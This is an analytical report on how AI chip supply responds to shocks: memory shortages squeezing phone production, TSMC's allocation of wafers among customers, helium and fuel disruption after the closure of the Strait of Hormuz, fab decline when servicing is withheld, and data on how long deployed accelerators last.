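- One bad die can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 dies had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of stacks would work.
- Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each pin, and memory makers struggle to reach that speed at acceptable yields.

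One accelerator therefore displaces many more phones through memory than through logic. The 288 GB of HBM in a B300 or a Rubin uses wafer capacity that could have produced about 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 110 to 140 phones with 8 GB each. Rubin systems also carry 1,536 GB of ordinary memory for each Vera CPU, which serves two accelerators. Including each accelerator's 768 GB share raises the total for a Rubin to between 200 and 240 phones.

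As AI companies bought more memory, some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025 and the price of flash storage by over 300%, according to CNAS. Phone and PC makers passed much of this increase on to buyers. In the spring of 2026, analysts expected PC sales to fall by 11% that year and phone sales by 13%. By August, the market research firm IDC expected a larger fall in phone shipments, of 16.7%, and a 27.6% rise in the average price, to $581 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). These forecasts imply that people would spend about 6% more on phones in total and get a sixth fewer of them.

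Smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, a record fall (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). IDC has since softened its forecast for the whole of 2026 to a 14% fall, but it expects another 12.6% fall in 2027 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*, 2026). It also expects PC shipments to drop to their lowest level since 2005, with a slight rebound in 2028 (TechSpot, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*, 2026).

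Lower phone and PC shipments free up fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary memory, because each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal in gigabytes to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would make only 20–27% of the HBM that AI companies wanted. A 14% fall across all consumer devices would free enough wafers to meet 11–15% of that demand. Samsung, and probably the other memory makers, had already planned for a consumer decline of 10–15%, so even this capacity would not be an unexpected gain.

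The price rises have also weakened suppliers' incentive to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its margins approached or passed those on HBM, which suppliers had sold under earlier contracts. AI companies would have to outbid phone makers and server operators to win more wafers for HBM, and many server operators are themselves AI companies.

### The Apple chips that may have been waiting for memory

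Apple is one of the largest buyers of both logic and memory chips, but in August 2026 the journalist Tim Culpan reported that TSMC was holding about $1 billion of Apple's new A20 Pro processors because the memory to go with them had not arrived. According to TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM*, Apple's new packaging method joins processor and memory while the processors are still on the wafer, so Apple can't stockpile finished processors and add memory later. The scarcest part therefore limits output of these phone chips, as it does for AI accelerators.

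The size of the pile is disputed. Culpan pointed to TSMC's inventory, which had risen from 80 to 87 days' worth in a quarter. According to tbreak, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo replied that inventory rises whenever TSMC introduces a new process, that the figure also covers raw materials and spare parts, and that Apple shares the 2 nm process with AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm. TSMC's chief financial officer had also attributed the increase mainly to the 2 nm ramp. Kuo is right that the inventory figure can't support the claim, but Culpan also had unnamed sources.

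Kuo says the shortage did force Apple to trim some shipment plans. Apple's chief financial officer warned that supply constraints on iPhones, Macs and iPads would "significantly intensify" in the quarter to September. If Apple could not get everything it wanted, smaller phone makers presumably fared worse.

### What stops AI companies from taking everything

Buyers have already secured much of the supply through long-term contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron and the other large memory makers have sold their DRAM and HBM capacity through 2027, and CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. These contracts protect some phone makers from losing supply to AI companies, and some AI companies from losing it to their rivals.

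TSMC also has reasons to keep Apple supplied. Apple's demand reached 130,000 wafers a month across all processes in 2025, and its manufacturing purchase commitments reached $56.2 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would need large customers like Apple to fill its fabs. Wei doubts some of AI companies' reported demand. He told analysts in July that each customer gives him an honest forecast, but that the combined total isn't accurate. TSMC therefore checks data centres' progress, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

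It is less clear how far TSMC protects supply for phone makers. It reportedly reserves wafers for Apple, yet Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. Trade reporting suggests that the shortage falls on phone-chip makers other than Apple, which would reconcile the two accounts. In September Chen described Nvidia and Apple as dominating TSMC's advanced capacity, with Amazon gaining 3 nm wafers. Liu reported in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (2026) that other phone-chip makers were moving their flagship products to 2 nm, partly to escape the crowded 3 nm lines. But 2 nm capacity was also short by September, and in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (2026) Liu expected these companies to keep dividing their products between processes through 2027.

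After this migration, phone wafers can't be used to make current accelerators such as Rubin, which need 3 nm. When Wei described in July how TSMC shifts capacity between processes, he mentioned 7, 5 and 3 nm but not 2 nm.

Making AI chips from spare logic wafers would also require enough HBM and packaging. A quarter of the phone wafers could supply 0.7 million Rubins, which would need about 200 million GB of HBM. That is around 5% of the year's HBM demand by Chiam and colleagues' figures, and HBM suppliers are sold out.

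### What carries over to a sudden loss

Rising demand caused the shortage, and supply kept growing throughout. 정 reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity will be about 70% higher in mid-2027 than at the end of 2025. AI companies could therefore expand while phone makers lost relatively little logic capacity. After a sudden loss of capacity, AI companies could gain wafers only if TSMC took them from other customers who had been counting on them. TSMC has not yet had to do that on a large scale, so its behaviour in 2026 is better evidence of which customers it favours than of how much it would take from the rest.

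A shock would also leave much less time to adjust than the shortage did. DRAM prices soared during 2025, but the record fall in phone shipments didn't come until the third quarter of 2026. Some steps can't be sped up, and a wafer already patterned with phone processors can't be turned into a wafer of accelerators. Even if TSMC gave AI companies every new wafer from the first day, for about five months they would have only what survived of their own earlier orders.

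Such an adjustment went badly for the car industry during the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a slump. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, so it was unavailable when car sales recovered. Buyers then placed duplicate orders to make sure they got some chips, which led chipmakers to overestimate demand. In a sudden shortage of accelerators, TSMC would probably face similarly inflated orders and have less time to send people to inspect data centres.

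Governments might also overrule the priorities TSMC and the memory makers chose. In 2021 the American, German and Japanese governments pressed Taiwan to help their carmakers. But putting cars first would take little capacity from AI companies. Carmakers account for only 4% of TSMC's revenue, and most of their chips use older processes, for which Wei says demand is weak outside a few areas. Military orders are also small. The US Defense Production Act lets the president give them priority, but only at companies under American jurisdiction, which would include TSMC's fabs in Arizona but not those in Taiwan.

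Phones and PCs are the only other products that use enough leading-edge wafers to make a large difference to AI. Governments have so far done little to protect them. None has stopped memory makers from favouring data centres, even as phone sales fell by a record amount. When the US government has intervened over scarce AI chips, it has favoured American buyers over foreign ones. Its rule on H200 sales to China, for example, requires exporters to certify that the sales won't divert capacity from the US market. In a crisis, governments might therefore fight harder over which country gets the AI chips than over whether TSMC should make phone chips instead.

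## Evidence from interrupted inputs: fabs without fuel, helium, spare parts or service engineers

An undamaged fab can still stop producing if it lacks electricity, gases, replacement parts or people who can repair its machines, and much of this comes from abroad. In the shortage of 2026, phone makers and AI companies competed for TSMC's wafers. When fabs run short of an input, TSMC and the memory makers are the buyers, and their output depends on whether they can outbid everyone else. The war in Iran tested whether they could do so for fuel and helium. There is much less evidence about spare parts and servicing, so part of that analysis relies on a simple model.

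### Fuel and helium after the closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, soon nearly stopped. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the closure disrupted about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and around a third of its helium. Most of that helium comes from Qatar, which separates it from natural gas. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute.

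Taiwan looked especially exposed. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. To replace all of it, they would have had to buy about eight times as much as before from other suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also generate 30–40% of their electricity from natural gas.

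Epoch AI nevertheless predicted in April that the closure probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers could pay more than almost anyone else. TSMC used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3.3% of the NT$2.89 trillion in revenue TSMC reported for 2024 (Epoch AI puts it under 3%). Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, but Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. A tenfold rise would have added costs equal to about 30% of TSMC's 2024 revenue. That would cut profits sharply, but TSMC (2026) reported an operating margin of 60.3% for the second quarter of 2026.

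The argument for helium is similar. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the global supply disappeared and chipmakers kept buying the same amount, they would use 36% of what was left, and other users would have 44% less. The adjustment would be painful for those users, who include hospitals with MRI scanners and makers of optical fibre, but chipmakers would have plenty of other buyers to outbid.

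Epoch AI presented all this tentatively, and the author said helium was further outside their expertise than oil and gas. The forecast is still useful evidence because it was made before most of the effects could have appeared.

### What happened to chip output

Iran lifted its blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in mid-June, then declared the strait shut again on 20 June, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In August, ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG carriers passing through, though some may have crossed with their transponders off. MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) describes the recovery that followed in September, and gCaptain's *LNG Trade Through Hormuz Extends Rebound Despite Shipping Risks* (2026) reports that it continued into October.

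Helium seems to have recovered more slowly than LNG. In November, Marketplace still described about 30% of world supply as cut off. Iranian strikes had also damaged a Qatari gas facility, and CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the shortage was affecting a range of industries.

Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia imposed temporary export controls on helium in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a similar Chinese measure on 10 July. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average price rise of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in June that helium was an overlooked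 bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

TSMC's sales show no sign of that bottleneck. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) implies that revenue from March to August was about 42% higher than a year earlier, compared with 30% for January and February. A weak June in 2025 inflates the first figure, but August's revenue was also 24% above March's. Wafers spend 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced fab, so if TSMC had started fewer of them in March, its sales would have been lower from about June or July. July and August were its highest-revenue months of the year up to then. Third-quarter revenue rose 16.2% from the second quarter, to $46.7 billion, and according to 张's transcript of the October earnings call, TSMC forecast a further rise of 12% to 16% for the fourth.

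Higher prices can explain only part of the rise in revenue. 3 nm wafers brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, so even the full 15% price increase that TechNode reported for them would have added less than 5% to the total. The rest must have come mostly from selling more wafers or more expensive types, such as the new 2 nm wafers. Counts of wafers shipped would be better evidence of output. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) shows shipments up 21% in the year to March, but nearly all of that growth came before the closure.

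TSMC said in April that it did not expect the war to affect its material supply in the near term, because it bought from several suppliers in different regions and held safety stock (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’*, 2026). It warned that war-related costs could reduce its profits, Good Morning America reported. Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to growing shipments of 2 nm chips, and Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* also treats higher war costs as secondary. TSMC later attributed tight supply to customers wanting more chips than it had the capacity to make (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

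Safety stocks can't explain the whole outcome. South Korea said in the spring that its helium reserves would last through June, but the shortage lasted months longer. Chipmakers also found new sources. Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three.

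The evidence is weaker for smaller firms and for memory. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations. SK Hynix said in March there was "almost no chance" of an effect on the company, but that was only days into the war. A chemistry professor told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any plant closing, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than production figures would be.

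Epoch AI's prediction therefore held up, at least for TSMC. But the closure cut off only part of the supply of two widely traded commodities, and other users could give up some of their share. Outbidding those users works only if ships can deliver the purchases, which a blockade of Taiwan could prevent. Taiwan's gas reserves would last days rather than months.

### A sudden power cut

Fabs cope far better with expensive electricity than with a sudden power cut. In June 2019 a power cut of about 13 minutes hit the flash-memory plants that Western Digital shared with Toshiba's memory business in Yokkaichi, Japan. It damaged wafers and machines, and Western Digital expected to lose about six exabytes of flash supply as a result. In February 2021 a winter storm forced Samsung to shut its fab in Austin, Texas. Samsung told investors that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, and production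 was not nearly back to normal until late March.

Power rationing announced in advance would do much less harm, because the fab could stop starting wafers, finish those already on the line and shut down in an orderly way. Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea to ration power to other businesses before fabs. An unstable grid would be the worst outcome for accelerator supply, because an advanced fab holds several months of unfinished wafers at any moment, and sudden outages could ruin them.

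### What a fab buys from its toolmakers

A fab that has power and gas still needs the companies that make its machines. ASML supplies lithography machines, the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply deposition and etching machines, and KLA, also American, supplies much of the inspection equipment. After a sale, these firms keep supplying parts, software and engineers, many of whom work full time in customers' fabs. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €6.5 billion in 2024, or 23% of its sales. The services division at Applied Materials brought in about the same share of that company's revenue.

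| What the fab needs | Examples | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumables | Light-sensitive chemicals, process gases, polishing pads | The step stops when the stock runs out |
| Wear parts | Chamber linings, seals, vacuum pumps | Machines drop out one at a time |
| Calibration | Alignment, checks against reference wafers | More dies fail testing, even while the machines run |
| Software | Updates, fault diagnosis | Faults take longer to find |
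| Resident engineers | Specialists in one type of machine | Routine repairs slow down and difficult ones stop |

Several firms sell some of the simpler spare parts, but many other parts come only from the company that built the machine. If a government forbids that company to deliver them, the fab can't legally buy replacements at any price. It then has only the parts in stock, and output declines as machines fail.

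### A simple model of the decline

Chip production lines group similar machines together, and every wafer must pass through all the groups, usually many times. The line therefore runs at the pace of its weakest group, just as accelerator output depends on the scarcest part. Suppose that 5% of the working machines in a group fail beyond repair each month. The share still working after *t* months is:

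*share working = 0.95^t*

If 5% of machines failed each month, 74% would survive six months and 54% would survive a year. The 5% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2% a month, 89% would survive six months, but at 10% only 53% would.

Those figures describe an average group, but some groups would lose more machines by chance. If a line had 30 groups of 20 machines each, all with the same 5% failure rate and no spare capacity, the weakest group would have between 10 and 11 machines left after six months. The line could then run at about 52% of its old pace, although 74% of its machines still worked. Two or three failures matter more in a smaller group. If each group had only five machines, the weakest of the 30 would have about 31% of its machines left.

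Real fabs have several ways to slow the decline. The table applies them to an average group.

| Measure | Output after 6 months | Output after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 54% |
| 15% more machines than the line needs | 85% | 62% |
| Enough stored parts for every repair in the first three months | 86% | 63% |
| Stripping one failed machine to repair two others | 90% | 82% |
| All three | 100% | 99% |

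The three measures together work far better than any one of them. Stored parts postpone the first permanent loss by three months. Stripping some machines for parts then reduces losses from 5% a month to about 1.7%, and the spare machines make up for those losses for another eight months. Output would begin to fall only after about 11 months.

This is probably too optimistic for a real line. Stripping a broken machine for parts helps only if the parts that other machines need still work, and machines of the same type tend to wear out the same component. A fab may also have plenty of spare capacity in cleaning and very little in lithography. And the model counts machines that run, but a badly calibrated machine can keep running while it spoils wafers. If 80% of the machines ran and the share of good dies fell from 70% to 60%, output of good dies would be 69% of normal.

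### Chinese fabs under servicing limits

The longest test of withheld servicing has been in China. In October 2022 the United States barred American companies and individuals from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. Within days, KLA and Lam Research reportedly withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash memory. The Netherlands later required export licences for ASML's better immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV), and then for older immersion machines.

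Chinese output did not collapse. YMTC later produced denser memory chips than before. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC reported using more than 90% of its capacity in mid-2025. A fab that permanently lost 5% of its machines every month would have had only about 16% of them left after three years. Either Chinese engineers could repair most faults, or the fabs kept getting parts and new machines.

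Both seem to have happened. The restrictions applied mainly to advanced production, so toolmakers could keep serving older lines, and non-American staff could do some of the work their American colleagues had stopped doing. Chinese firms also bought enormous quantities of equipment while they still could, and China accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the first half of 2024. Domestic toolmakers replaced some foreign suppliers, and smugglers and intermediaries helped supply parts. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of what a complete cutoff would do.

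In May 2025 SMIC warned that a problem during annual maintenance had affected the precision of its machines and reduced yields. It forecast that revenue would fall 4% to 6% the following quarter. One would expect such trouble at a fab with less outside help, but maintenance accidents also happen at fabs with full support, so this case can't show how much harm the restrictions have done.

### Hanmi's dispute with SK Hynix

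A commercial dispute in South Korea affected AI hardware more directly. Hanmi Semiconductor makes thermocompression bonders, the machines that join memory dies into HBM stacks, and had supplied nearly all of SK Hynix's. SK Hynix then ordered bonders from a rival, Hanwha Semitech, and in April 2025 Korean newspapers reported that Hanmi had responded by withdrawing its service engineers from SK Hynix's plant. Hanmi also reportedly raised its prices and began charging for maintenance that had been free.

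SK Hynix ordered machines from both companies in May and reported record revenue for the second quarter, so the withdrawal caused no visible loss of HBM. Such a loss would have been surprising, because at a failure rate of 5%, a month without repairs disables at most 5% of a group's machines, and a company's own technicians can handle the most common faults on machines they use every day.

The dispute is better evidence about bargaining. Hanmi could put pressure on the world's leading HBM supplier without withholding any new machines. SK Hynix still needed Hanmi, but it had an alternative because it had already started working with Hanwha. Buyers of EUV machines have no alternative supplier.

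### Delayed maintenance at TSMC

TSMC has voluntarily gone through a milder version of this disruption by postponing maintenance on its 3 nm lines, as CNAS described. Postponing maintenance raises output at once because a machine under maintenance makes no wafers, but it hurts production later if parts wear out before anyone replaces them.

TSMC's results for the first three quarters of 2026 show no such cost. This suggests that a leading-edge line can run for some months with less maintenance than planned, but not that it can run without repairs. TSMC chose which jobs to postpone, presumably the least urgent, and could still call an engineer or order a part whenever a machine broke down.

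The practice also makes TSMC more vulnerable to a real cutoff. Some machines would already be overdue for service, with worn parts, when the cutoff began. If that raised permanent failures from 5% to 6% a month, 69% of machines would survive six months instead of 74%. The lines would also have no spare capacity to absorb the first failures, so the table's row for 15% spare machines would not apply to them.

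### Why EUV lines could decline faster

Most of the machines in the Chinese and Korean cases are easier to maintain than the ones that make leading-edge logic. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the debris gradually dirties a mirror that only ASML's supply chain can replace. Older lithography machines have no equivalent part. Mature fabs can also often buy used machines for spares, but few used EUV machines reach the market.

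TSMC would still have some advantages over a Chinese fab. It owns more EUV machines than any other company, spread over several sites, so it could take parts from machines on less valuable lines to keep the 3 nm lines running. ASML also employs thousands of people in Taiwan, many of them local, who could keep servicing the machines after a break in shipping until parts ran out. If servicing were banned instead, TSMC would still have its stored parts but would lose the people who know best how to fit them.

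Older machines can only partly replace EUV machines. SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips without EUV by printing some layers in several passes, but this takes more steps and produces fewer good dies. Rubin and the TPU v7 could not switch to such a process without a redesign. If a shortage of working EUV machines limited output, TSMC would have to choose whose 3 nm orders to cut, no matter how many of its etching and deposition machines still worked.

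## Field records: how long deployed accelerators last

If every fab stopped, the accelerators already in data centres would keep running. The world's computing capacity would shrink only as fast as they broke down or their owners switched them off. Estimates of that speed run from well under 1% a year to claims that no chip outlives its third year. Much of the disagreement comes from using "failure" and "lifespan" for four different things:

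- An interruption is a fault that stops a job, such as a training run. The accelerator may be working again within minutes.
- A permanent failure leaves an accelerator that nobody can repair, or that isn't worth repairing.
- Retirement is an owner's decision to switch off a working accelerator, usually because a newer one does more work for the same electricity.
- Depreciation is an accounting entry that spreads the purchase price over several years. It has no effect on the hardware.

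Only permanent failures and retirements reduce the installed stock. A cutoff would give owners strong reasons to postpone retirement, so the rate of permanent failure matters most. It is also the hardest to find data on. Engineers publish interruption counts because interruptions slow training, and companies have to report depreciation, but few disclose how many accelerators they scrap.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

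The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9% a year, and it rests on a count of interruptions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions and faults in their HBM caused 72, which makes 220 together. Scaled up to a year:

*220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%*

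Including every GPU-related problem, which Meta puts at 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, would raise the rate to about 10%.

The calculation is correct, but it counts faults that stopped training, not GPUs that Meta lost. In this kind of training all the accelerators have to work at the same time, so a fault in one stops the whole job. Each fault is counted the same way whether the GPU needs a restart or has to be thrown away.

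*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, separates failures that can be resolved by restarting training on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where it could resolve 73% of failures. If those shares applied to the GPU faults in the Llama 3 run, between 2.4% and 7% of the GPUs a year would have needed more than a restart, though some of those would have needed only a reset.

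One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and corrupted data interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers.

That job also gives a more recent failure rate. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. HBM faults caused 22.9% of them, and faults in the GPUs' computing circuits caused 7.4%. Assuming eight GPUs per server, these two kinds of fault together come to about 3.2% of GPUs a year, roughly a third of the Llama 3 rate. Faults in devices on the servers' internal connections (PCIe) caused another 18% of interruptions, and some of those devices were GPUs, so the rate could be as high as 5%.

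Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in GPU computing faults partly to aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. If Meta removes a GPU before it interrupts a job, that GPU isn't counted, so interruption counts can miss some permanent losses even though they usually overstate the total.

The exaggeration grows with the size of the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each failure destroyed a GPU, the cluster would lose 29% of its GPUs in a year. Meta's problem was lost time, because restarting took up to 10 minutes and left only 44% of the time for useful training. New software that keeps most of the cluster training while one group of GPUs recovers raised that share to 80%.

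### Errors and replacements on Delta

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, is one of the few systems with published counts of both errors and replaced GPUs. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. They extracted serious GPU errors from the system logs and merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds. They then compared when the errors occurred with when users' jobs failed.

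| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-management errors, sometimes due to faulty user code | 8,863 | 1,737 |
| Errors in the GPU's onboard control processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in the links between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 GPUs per year | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The A100s produced 14,821 serious errors, or about 3,700 for every A100 that staff replaced. The replacement rates are imprecise. Staff replaced only two H100s, so the 95% interval for the H100s' annual replacement rate runs from about 0.1% to 3%.

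The four A100s had stopped booting, and both H100s had memory faults. An H100 went an average of 88,768 hours, or about ten years, between uncorrectable memory errors, compared with 32 years for an A100. Most of the difference is because these H100s had 96 GB of memory and the A100s had 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors was only 24% shorter.

Most such errors don't ruin the GPU. It can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, or stop the affected program before the error spreads, and these defences worked for 92% of the H100 errors. But the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, despite having 2.4 times the memory. Newer accelerators have even more memory. At the H100's error rate per gigabyte, a B300 with 288 GB would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 3.4 years. The effect on its lifespan would depend on how well its repair mechanisms had scaled with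 its memory.

Delta's GPUs are probably under less strain than an AI company's. The A100s were busy only 51% of the time and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept them below 50°C. The replacement counts also exclude the testing period before normal operation, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware.

Cui and colleagues also simulated how many spare GPUs a large training job would need. For a month-long job using all 608 H100s, with failed servers taking 2.2 hours to return, they found that 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, would keep the job available 99.9% of the time. If recovery took five minutes, 2% would be enough.

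*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives a range of 5–20%. It covers a different period, ending in May 2024, and includes 400 A40s, a GPU for lighter work. It also reports that GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as other GPU hardware, whereas the published version identifies memory as the H100's weak point. These findings are compatible. Memory errors were rare on the A100s compared with other faults, but Delta's H100s had only just entered service when the earlier data ended, and they later had more memory errors and far fewer other faults.

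Most of the GPUs that the spares fill in for are back within hours, and the average Delta server was available more than 99% of the time, so neither 5% nor 20% is an attrition rate.

### Six years of survival data from Titan

The longest detailed record comes from older chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for most of the period from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability depended strongly on cooling. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom.

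In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads survival rates off the study's charts. More than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived for three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in that cage's best-cooled positions but only somewhat above 60% in its worst-cooled ones. These six-year rates correspond to annual losses of less than 2% and up to 8%, respectively, for the same model of GPU.

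The other cages did worse. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that uses the Titan data, records the first failure, if any, of 19,319 GPUs. In 1,127 cases the server lost contact with the GPU, and in 3,093 the GPU had a memory error that it could detect but not correct. About 22% of the GPUs failed at least once, or roughly 4% a year. According to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both kinds of error could lead to replacement, but some of these GPUs may have returned to service.

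Titan's record also reflects manufacturing problems, which forced Oak Ridge to rework the GPUs three times, twice on their mechanical assembly and once on their circuit boards. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only the older batch of GPUs because the newer batch probably failed in a different way. Manufacturing problems could affect today's installed stock on a larger scale, because so many recent accelerators share one design, the B300.

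### Young clusters and vendor repairs

Most installed accelerators are far younger than Titan's were when it shut down. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, as it did by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, about 60% of it is less than a year old. Early failures therefore matter more than they would in a stock that grew slowly.

Operators can often reduce failure rates quickly. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs whose daily failure rate started at 2%. Engineers cut it to 0.1% by dealing with recurring problems such as memory errors, and they kept unreliable machines out of large training runs. Even 0.1% a day adds up to 37% a year, so most of these failures were presumably repairable.

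*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with two AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If those are percentages of eight-GPU servers, and each failure involved one GPU, about 3–7.5% of the GPUs failed each year.

When a GPU fails under warranty, the vendor can normally replace it. In a cutoff, with no new production, vendors would have to rely on stored and refurbished parts, and some faults that are repairable today would become permanent losses. Interruption counts, which now overstate attrition, would then overstate it by less.

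There is much less public evidence on Blackwell and on Google's TPUs. Goedecke notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at "100% utilization". This shows that TPUs can last that long under heavy use, but not what share of them do. The best available guide to Blackwell is still Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, but it is a weak one because Blackwell chips carry more memory, draw more power and often sit in racks of 72 connected GPUs.

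### How soon newer chips replace old ones

A chip that still works can become too slow for its original job. Epoch AI measures this with a chip design's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward that are no longer in frontier use, the median lifespan was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

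Epoch AI counted a design as out of use after seven months without a new frontier model trained on it, since 95% of past gaps between such models were shorter. The median leaves out designs that are still in use, so it may rise as they drop out. But models often come out weeks or months after their training ends, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long.

The measure describes chip designs, not the individual chips that attrition removes. An H100 installed two years after the design's release has less time left in frontier training than one from the first batch. After that, the same chip can still run finished models for customers or train smaller ones.

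### The claim that chips last one to three years

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. One reason is physical wear. The main evidence for this is an unnamed Google architect's estimate that GPUs at 60–70% utilisation last one or two years, or three at most. The other reason is obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as an H100.

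Goedecke traced the architect's estimate to an anonymous investor's social media post, which apparently quoted an interview from a service that pays industry insiders to answer questions. Paid insiders have a reason to sound certain, and the post included no failure data.

Delta's records contradict the estimate more directly. Its 448 A100s ran for almost two and a half years at 51% average utilisation, not far below the level the architect described, and staff replaced fewer than 1% of them. If GPUs lasted one or two years, most would have needed replacing. Harder use and worse cooling would shorten their lives, but even in poorly cooled positions in the bottom cage, most of Titan's GPUs survived for six years.

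Obsolescence is a better argument, but it depends on the supply of newer chips, and many old ones are still in use. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said the company had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. Garman had a commercial interest in saying so, and as Goedecke points out, AWS might have been replacing broken A100s from a store of unused ones. But customers were evidently still willing to pay for six-year-old designs.

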